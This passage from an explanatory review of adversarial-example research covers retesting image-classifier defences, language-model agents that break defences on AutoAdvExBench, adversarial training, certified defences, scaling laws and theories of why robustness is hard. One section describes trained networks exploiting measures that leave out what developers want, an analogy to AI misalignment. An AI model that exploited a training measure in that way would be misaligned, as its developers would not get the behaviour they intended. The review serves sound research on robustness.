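| MeanSparse (2024), second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition appeared to raise robust accuracy by one to five points, but under a better attack, each model scored lower than it had without the addition. For the neural ODE block, the better attack included altered images computed on the original model, so attacking from outside the defence again worked better than attacking from within. These errors are far smaller than a fall from 50% to zero, but much of the recent progress on such leaderboards has come in steps of a few points, so an error of that size can wipe out a claimed improvement.

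Researchers can also design around a fixed test, even by accident. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. He also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. The benchmarks largely ended the most embarrassing failures among the defences they cover, but someone still needs to study each new defence and design attacks specifically for it.

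### Automating the retests

If skilled people are the bottleneck, software might take over some of their work. Tramèr and colleagues found that none of their attacks would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But they were writing before language models could write and debug research code.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues used AutoAdvExBench to test whether an agent built on a language model could break each defence by itself. To build the benchmark, they had searched the literature for working defences. Some defences had simplified code and resembled homework exercises. The others used the code researchers had released with their papers.

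One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Exercise scores alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about which of the two was better at breaking real defences.

Those scores date from March 2025, and current agents probably do better. When an agent succeeds only 21% of the time, its failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, and a person would still have to examine it. The agent's successful attacks are still useful, because anyone can confirm one by running the altered images through the model, and each saves an expert from spending days on a defence that does not work.

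## The defences that held, and how far they got

Only adversarial training and certified defences survived retesting. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool without proving that it is robust, while a certified defence comes with a proof for each input it covers. On the field's main benchmark, adversarial training raised the best robust accuracy from 44% in 2018 to 66% in 2020 and 74% in 2024. That record still stands, and some evidence suggests that 100% is unattainable.

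### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained models on images altered by their one-step attack in 2014. Three years later Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method the form that researchers still use. They looked for the parameters $\theta$ that keep a model's loss low even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

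The attacker controls the maximum inside the brackets and the developer controls the minimum outside them. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. In a typical recent version, with a limit of 8/255, the program does the following for each batch of training images:

1. It gives every image a random starting change within the limit.
2. It takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 2/255.
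3. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and attacks the updated model afresh.

The finished model is an ordinary network with different parameters. It has no added component that obstructs the gradient, so standard attacks usually give a fair measure of its robustness.

An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Ordinary training uses the equivalent of about three forward runs of the network per step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted 27 forward runs for an adversarial step, 21 of them to alter the images.

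The program also can only approximate the worst permitted change. Training therefore reduces a loss that may be lower than the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

### Certified defences

Randomized smoothing can turn almost any classifier into one with a robustness guarantee. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, the new set of noisy copies largely overlaps with the old one, so the vote cannot shift far.

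Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out in 2019 how far an attacker would have to go to change the winner. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper limit for the runner-up. The answer cannot change within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

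The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The runner-up's probability is at most $1-p_A$, and substituting that for $p_B$ gives the simpler $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and at least 99% of noisy copies would get the label "cat", then $R = 0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.58 covers changes of up to 2.7/255 to every value at once. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. To certify that distance with $\sigma$ at 0.25, the probability of "cat" would have to be within about a trillionth of 1. With $\sigma$ at 1, a probability of 96% would be enough, but that much noise hides most of the picture, and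 the classifier would make many more mistakes.

The program also has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, every copy gets the same label, and the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of issuing a false certificate. The largest radius the tester can certify is then 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. Brau and colleagues say that the amount of computation and the small remaining chance of error strongly hinder the method's use. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports tests on small devices, including a Raspberry Pi.

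Lipschitz-bounded networks provide a certificate from a single run. Their designers build every layer so that it cannot stretch distances: if two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the layer's outputs are at most $d$ apart. A stack of such layers cannot stretch distances either, so the network's scores cannot change much when the image changes a little. If the top two scores are $F_1$ and $F_2$, and $L$ is the most by which the network can stretch a distance (here 1), the answer cannot change within

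$$R=\frac{F_1-F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

A lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, a radius commonly used to test these networks. Most conventional networks also have a finite $L$, but simple estimates of it are usually so high that the certified radius is close to zero. Attention layers, on which today's language models depend, have no finite $L$. Designers can substitute other operations, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

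A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If a model confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a large enough certified radius.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its own Lipschitz-bounded networks with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and ship. The table shows some of the results.

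| Year | Method | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| 2022 | AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| 2025 | BRO | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| 2025 | BRO | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, larger network | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

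At the small radius, certified accuracy has risen by about 20 points in five years. At the larger radius, AOL's 49.0% from 2022 is still the best result without synthetic data, though it comes at a large loss of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues needed networks with two billion parameters for both results.

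The 81.7% covers much smaller changes than the 74% that adversarial training has reached. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image twelve times as far as a radius of 36/255 allows. For the 8/255 limit, RobustBench lists a 2020 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy only to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Few models have a robustness known so precisely, but this one misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

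### The record on CIFAR-10

The next table shows how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel and the strongest attack known for each model. All eight models used adversarial training. The numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width.

| Published | Network | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
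| ICLR 2018 (Madry) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| ICML 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | outside photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | outside photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | outside photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| ICML 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
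| BMVC 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ICML 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The score rose by almost 22 points up to October 2020 and by less than eight in the next four years. The leaderboard listed no higher score in April 2026, and Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest model listed still dated from 2024. Leaderboards only show what people submit, so a better model may exist. Researchers may also have lost interest in the benchmark, in which case the two-year pause is weaker evidence of how hard the problem is.

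Progress on harder datasets has been slower. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%, set in 2023, up from 36.88% in October 2020. For ImageNet, Bunzel reports a best score of 62.12%, but against an attacker limited to 4/255, half the usual allowance. That score was measured with AutoAttack alone, and the model uses MeanSparse, the add-on whose CIFAR-10 scores fell by two to three points under a stronger attack.

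### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on unaltered images than undefended classifiers do. Papers on robustness seldom show how many more, because they compare new models with earlier robust ones. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with undefended classifiers, and this table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Their average ordinary accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to an undefended network of the same or similar design | Gap between the ten most robust models and the best undefended one |
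|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison with similar networks is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best undefended classifiers often use newer designs. But it is approximate. For about half the models across Bunzel's four benchmarks, nobody had published an undefended score for exactly the same network, so he used a related one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 points to 14.0.

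The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk but still matters to anyone deciding whether to use these models. The defended model that holds the CIFAR-10 record gets 6.3% of unaltered images wrong, while the best undefended model gets 0.5% wrong. A company that expects few attacks would accept about twelve times as many everyday errors for protection it might never need.

Some of the lost accuracy on unaltered images can be recovered. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 83.08% ordinary accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. MixedNUTS therefore gains almost eight points on unaltered images and loses less than one under attack. Some theorists argue that part of the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is unavoidable.

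### Where the gains came from

New training methods, larger networks, more data and more computing power all contributed to the rise from 44.04% to 73.71%. RobustBench lists enough models to roughly separate their effects.

The effect of new methods is clearest among models that share a network design and use no additional images. For WideResNet-34-10, the best score rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. The 2019 improvement came from TRADES, which trains a model to classify the original image correctly and to produce similar outputs for the altered copy. Two attempts published in 2024 reached 57.09% and 57.30%. The total gain was about 14 points, 12 of them by 2020, though better tuning or longer training may explain some of it.

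Additional training data also had a large effect. The October 2020 paper trained WideResNet-70-16 with and without outside photographs, which raised its score from 57.14% to 65.87%. Synthetic images later did even better, especially once image generators improved. A 2021 model of the same design reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images, while a 2023 model reached 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where the best scores with that network are 30.03% without additional images, 36.88% with outside photographs and 42.66% with 50 million synthetic images.

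Larger networks helped less. With the same outside photographs, going from WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 added three percentage points. Without outside photographs, the larger network reached 57.14%, only one point above the best WideResNet-34-10 result of the same year.

The last increase came mostly from computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the 2023 record holder was too large for its computing budget and was trained on too few images. With about the same budget, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the older model. With more computing power, they reached 73.71%.

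These contributions depend on one another, so they can't be separated exactly, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. New training methods mattered most in the early years, and since 2020 nearly all the improvement in the record has come from better synthetic data and more computation. Certified defences seem to be following the same pattern. Synthetic images added almost eight points to BRO's certified accuracy at the smaller radius. Without such images, new designs and larger networks added about nine points between AOL in 2022 and LipNeXt in 2026. Researchers can keep raising scores this way for a while without understanding the problem any better.

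### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss. It can be written as

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

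$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $q$ is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (the Fréchet inception distance, or FID), and a value of zero means no measurable difference. The loss combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. A second fit converts it into robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

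This accuracy was measured with a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, so it is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula correctly predicted losses for two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

For the record model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (some of them repeats), the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%. The network's limited size accounts for 0.06 of that loss and the limited number of images for 0.08. The other 0.56 would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality.

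Because the exponents are small, further progress takes far more compute. Halving the 0.06 takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the 0.08 takes 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and images, so doing both would take more than 350 times as much and add about five percentage points.

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that, with unlimited parameters and training images, robust accuracy would level off at about 84% with the best image generator they had and at 90% with perfect synthetic images. They estimate that matching human performance, even with perfect images, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. By their formula for training compute, that is roughly 700 million times what the record model needed.

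The ceiling is much less certain than the finding that progress takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated it across nine orders of magnitude from one type of network and one dataset. A different formula that they fitted to the same kind of data has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. Both formulas also assume today's training methods, and a better method could change all the constants. They conclude that meaningful progress will need more efficient training and better network designs.

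### Whether people can classify the same images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the method is limited, or that some of the test images have no right answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that fooled their record model after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4 classified the altered versions and rated their confidence. The people then classified the originals.

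The three people's accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals, and each person's fell by at least 21 points. If they had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted the picture. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. The attack had, for example, given a cat the features of a bird. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify.

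The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the model, so the result doesn't show how well people would do against images designed to fool them. The 90% figure for people is close to the formula's 90% ceiling, but that could partly be coincidence, because the alternative formula puts the ceiling at 87%.

Still, the study points to a real flaw in RobustBench. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 sometimes alters the correct answer on small CIFAR-10 photographs, but the benchmark assumes it never does. A classifier that labelled every image as people do would therefore lose about ten points for correct answers, and a model that scored 100% would be giving some labels that people would reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions similar earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters images too heavily and that its results depend on image resolution.

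The flaw probably matters more as models improve. An attacker can fool an undefended network with changes that mean nothing to a person. Many of those changes don't fool a robust network, so the attacker has to alter what the picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which images designed to fool robust networks also fooled people more often. The invalid images may also affect training. In one example from the 2024 study, the ordinary ten-step training attack turned a horse into something that could pass for a dog, but the model still had to learn to label it "horse".

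Correcting the benchmark still leaves the record model about 17 points behind people. Without the 727 invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. On images whose labels still fit, the model gets about one in five wrong under attack, nearly six times the estimated error rate for people on the same images.

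## Why the problem itself may be hard

Careless testing and weak incentives slowed the field, and they could slow other safety research too. But adversarial examples may also be unusually hard to eliminate. If that is the main reason progress was slow, the field's record is a poorer guide to other safety problems, because a mathematical obstacle to classifying altered photographs would slow work on those problems only if they shared it.

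Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much training data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. Theorists have proved results supporting the first three, but mostly for artificial problems much simpler than classifying photographs.

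### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied simplified "images" that are lists of $d$ numbers. Each image in one class is a fixed list of values plus random noise, and the other class uses the same values with their signs reversed. They set the noise so that a program could learn to classify new images with 99% accuracy from a single labelled example. Reaching 99% against an attacker who can change every number by up to $\epsilon$ takes roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and they proved that no learning method can do much better. A standard ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 one, so by this rule an ImageNet classifier would need seven times as many examples.

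A single example gives a rough estimate of each typical value. The errors in these thousands of estimates mostly cancel out on an ordinary image, but an attacker can shift each number in the image so that the errors add up.

The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second version of the problem, every number is exactly +1 or −1. The classifier can then undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, and one example is enough again. Images of handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that networks with a similar rounding step needed far fewer training examples to become robust on them. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

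On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small. Additional training images did later raise robust accuracy, which supports their suggestion. But Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that most of the record model's loss would remain even with unlimited images of the same quality.

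### More computation, or much larger networks

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. They proved that if one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to find a robust one grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Schmidt's problem, in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, has about $2^d$ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough. But the proof relies on comparing all the candidates, and there would be more than $10^{924}$ of them if the lists were as long as a CIFAR-10 image.

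For some tasks, there may be no efficient way to learn a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with two classes of points that a simple classifier can tell apart, but not robustly. The robust difference between the classes lies in a few hidden directions, and in almost any other direction both look like the same bell-shaped cloud. They proved that any method that learns only by querying averages over the data would need exponentially many queries in the data's dimension, $d$. Most learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) then proved that a related task is hard under a standard assumption from cryptography.

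These proofs show that robust learning can be intractable even when ordinary learning is easy. They don't show that this is true of classifying photographs, because the researchers designed the tasks in the proofs to be hard. Gradient descent has already made image classifiers partly robust.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a robust network has to be. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters closely fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ dimensions, even though their labels contain some noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most by which the network can stretch a distance is then at least

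$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A small Lipschitz constant $L$ protects a network against small changes to its input. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples of dimension $d$, but keeping $L$ small as well takes about $nd$. The proof uses the fact that a function that changes slowly is nearly constant over most high-dimensional data, so its chance of fitting $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits the labels.

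Bubeck and Sellke compared this with earlier experiments on handwritten digits. They estimated that digits really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, and from that predicted that a robust network would need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. They call this reasoning "highly speculative". It is also hard to check, because even the two-billion-parameter networks that Hu and colleagues certified on ImageNet have only a fifth as many parameters as the lower estimate.

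Network size doesn't seem to be the main limit on CIFAR-10. The dataset has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so the law would require about 150 million parameters even if every pixel value counted as a separate dimension. The record model has 366 million and still gets a quarter of the test images wrong under attack. Counting its synthetic training images would raise the requirement far above 366 million, but less than a tenth of the model's loss comes from its limited size, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula.

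The law also depends on assumptions about the data, mainly that slowly changing functions are nearly constant over most of it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without that assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as examples that depend on one another. The law doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network fits the noise in its labels. Meeting the law's size requirement also doesn't guarantee that a network is robust.

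### A conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which a robust classifier has to give up some ordinary accuracy.

Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one reliable feature and many weak ones, say 10,000. The reliable feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class. A single weak feature has the same sign as the correct class 51% of the time.

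Together, the weak features predict the class better than the reliable one does. Their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only if noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong class, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can lower the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

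A classifier can't combine the two kinds of feature to get the highest accuracy both with and without an attacker. Suppose the reliable feature is +1 but the weak features point to −1. Without an attacker, this normally means that the correct class is −1 and the reliable feature is wrong. With an attacker, it usually means that the correct class is +1 and someone has shifted the weak features. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to give the same answer.

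To be accurate on ordinary inputs, it must trust the weak features in such conflicts. If its ordinary error rate is $\delta$, it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fraction $\delta/0.05$ of them. This limits its accuracy under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le 0.95\times\frac{\delta}{0.05}=19\,\delta$$

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 95% |
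| Uses only the 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Any classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |

More data or a better training method would not help here. But the conflict exists only because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and no other robust feature can correct it. If the reliable feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and never make a mistake, with or without an attacker.

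*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found early evidence of a similar trade-off in real networks. It compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. But that doesn't show that the trade-off was unavoidable.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is avoidable on the usual benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change a pixel by only 0.031. They also found gaps well above the attack size in three other datasets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. If classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust.

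That proof builds its classifier from every image in each class, including those nobody has photographed yet. It therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to learn one. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, because robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for two of the methods.

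The leaderboard's current top model has much higher ordinary and robust accuracy than early robust models, which also suggests that the early models were far from an unavoidable limit.

### Useful but fragile patterns

The weak features in Tsipras's problem are evidence about the correct class, even though an attacker can easily reverse them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation with changes within the limit.

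Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They chose a new class at random for each training image.
2. They altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class. A picture that looked like a cat to any person might now have the label "dog".
4. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

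The labels in the training set would look random to a person. Yet the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the tiny alterations to the training images, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

One objection is that the alterations may have added faint traces of features people can see. In a stricter version of the experiment, the new label depended on the old one, so every cat might be labelled a dog. Anything visible in the picture then consistently pointed to a wrong answer. A network that relied on it would have done badly on real photographs, but the network still got 43.7% of them right.

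This account also explains why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network.

They also tried the reverse, constructing training images that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. In his online notes, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, since updated), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that the fragile patterns carry over to real photographs, but he is less convinced that the networks trained on "robust" features would withstand new attacks.

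Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to have found the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite another researcher who built some that contain no useful patterns, so a network trained on them learns nothing of value. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are really useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with classifiers trained on labelled images, so the patterns may matter only to models trained that way.

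Of these explanations, this one applies most easily to other safety problems. The developers rewarded accuracy on ordinary images, and the network used whatever raised it, including patterns that no person would rely on. Something similar can happen whenever developers train a system on a measure that leaves out part of what they want. The results about pixel counts and smooth functions depend much more on the details of image classification.

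### How much a network will call a cat

A more recent explanation, from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), starts from the number of images that a network classifies as, for example, cats. The paper defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%.

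To sample it, they began with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", keeping every value within the legal range. They stopped when the probability passed 90%, and then repeated the process from new noise. They estimated the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images vary substantially:

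$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images varied equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the result would be 20. The second estimate uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates the dimension of high-dimensional sets, so its large values are lower bounds.

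| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an undefended network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | at least 150 |

The images that the undefended network accepts vary in 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs vary in about 10 by the same measure. The paper's summary compares the 3,060 with about 20 for photographs, but the 20 comes from a different measure.

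The result was similar for larger images. For an undefended ImageNet network, the dimension was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as those it matched to a string of random letters.

They argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, some part of it lies close to any picture of a dog, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. In a simplified model, they replaced the set with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. Each direction in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6 on average to its squared distance from a random image, for a total of $(D-d)/6$. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional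 ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 directions. The model reproduces the trend but doesn't explain how small real attacks are, since changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3.

They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies ranging from zero to the top of the leaderboard. As they had predicted, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. The accepted images usually looked like noise to people. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimensions.

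The correlation is striking, but the sampling method may produce part of it. The search starts from noise and ends as soon as the network's confidence is high. If a small change is enough to get there, the final images are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension is high. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. The experiment does show that near almost any noise image there is another image that an undefended network will label with high confidence, but its dimension and distance results are not independent evidence.

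The comparison with people also has a weakness. Salvatore and colleagues used photographs to represent the images that people would call a cat. But people still see a cat if any of a photograph's 3,072 pixel values changes slightly, so the full set of images they would call a cat also extends at least a little way in every direction. The researchers also didn't test whether reducing the dimension directly improves robustness, so adversarial training might lower the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms.

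Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception" and say alignment may be even harder, because developers want good behaviour across an exponentially large range of images and text. The experiment covers only image models, so extending its results to alignment is an analogy. How worrying the analogy is depends on whether an AI system will meet the strange inputs on which it would fail. Attackers look for such inputs, but ordinary users may never come across them.

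### Human vision as a counterexample

People easily recognise most adversarial images, which is strong evidence that robust classifiers exist. In 2018 Fawzi and colleagues derived limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, including human vision. Schmidt and colleagues object that such limits don't explain why adversarial images fool networks when people can still recognise them. Bubeck and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from human vision, though they note that people also make some mistakes.

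However, people also misclassified some altered images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, though fewer than the record model did. They made some of these mistakes because the attack had really changed what the picture showed. This is compatible with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, because an altered photograph of a cat can look like a bird and still be closer, pixel by pixel, to the original than to any photograph of a bird.

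The comparison also favours people because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Experimenters instead show people images designed to fool networks, and those images often fail to fool other networks too. A direct attack on human vision might find more weaknesses, although there is little sign that changes too faint to notice could make someone with time to look mistake a cat for guacamole.

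Human vision may give up some accuracy for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, and suggest that the models may be using fragile patterns that people ignore. A model that also ignored these patterns would score lower on those benchmarks, but it might make few mistakes that a person would notice.

Human vision is weak evidence about how easily a machine could learn to be robust. Evolution and years of seeing moving, three-dimensional objects shape human vision, while a CIFAR-10 classifier usually learns from small labelled pictures. Robust machine vision could therefore require far more data or computation than researchers have used, or a training method that nobody has tried.

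## The same problem in language models

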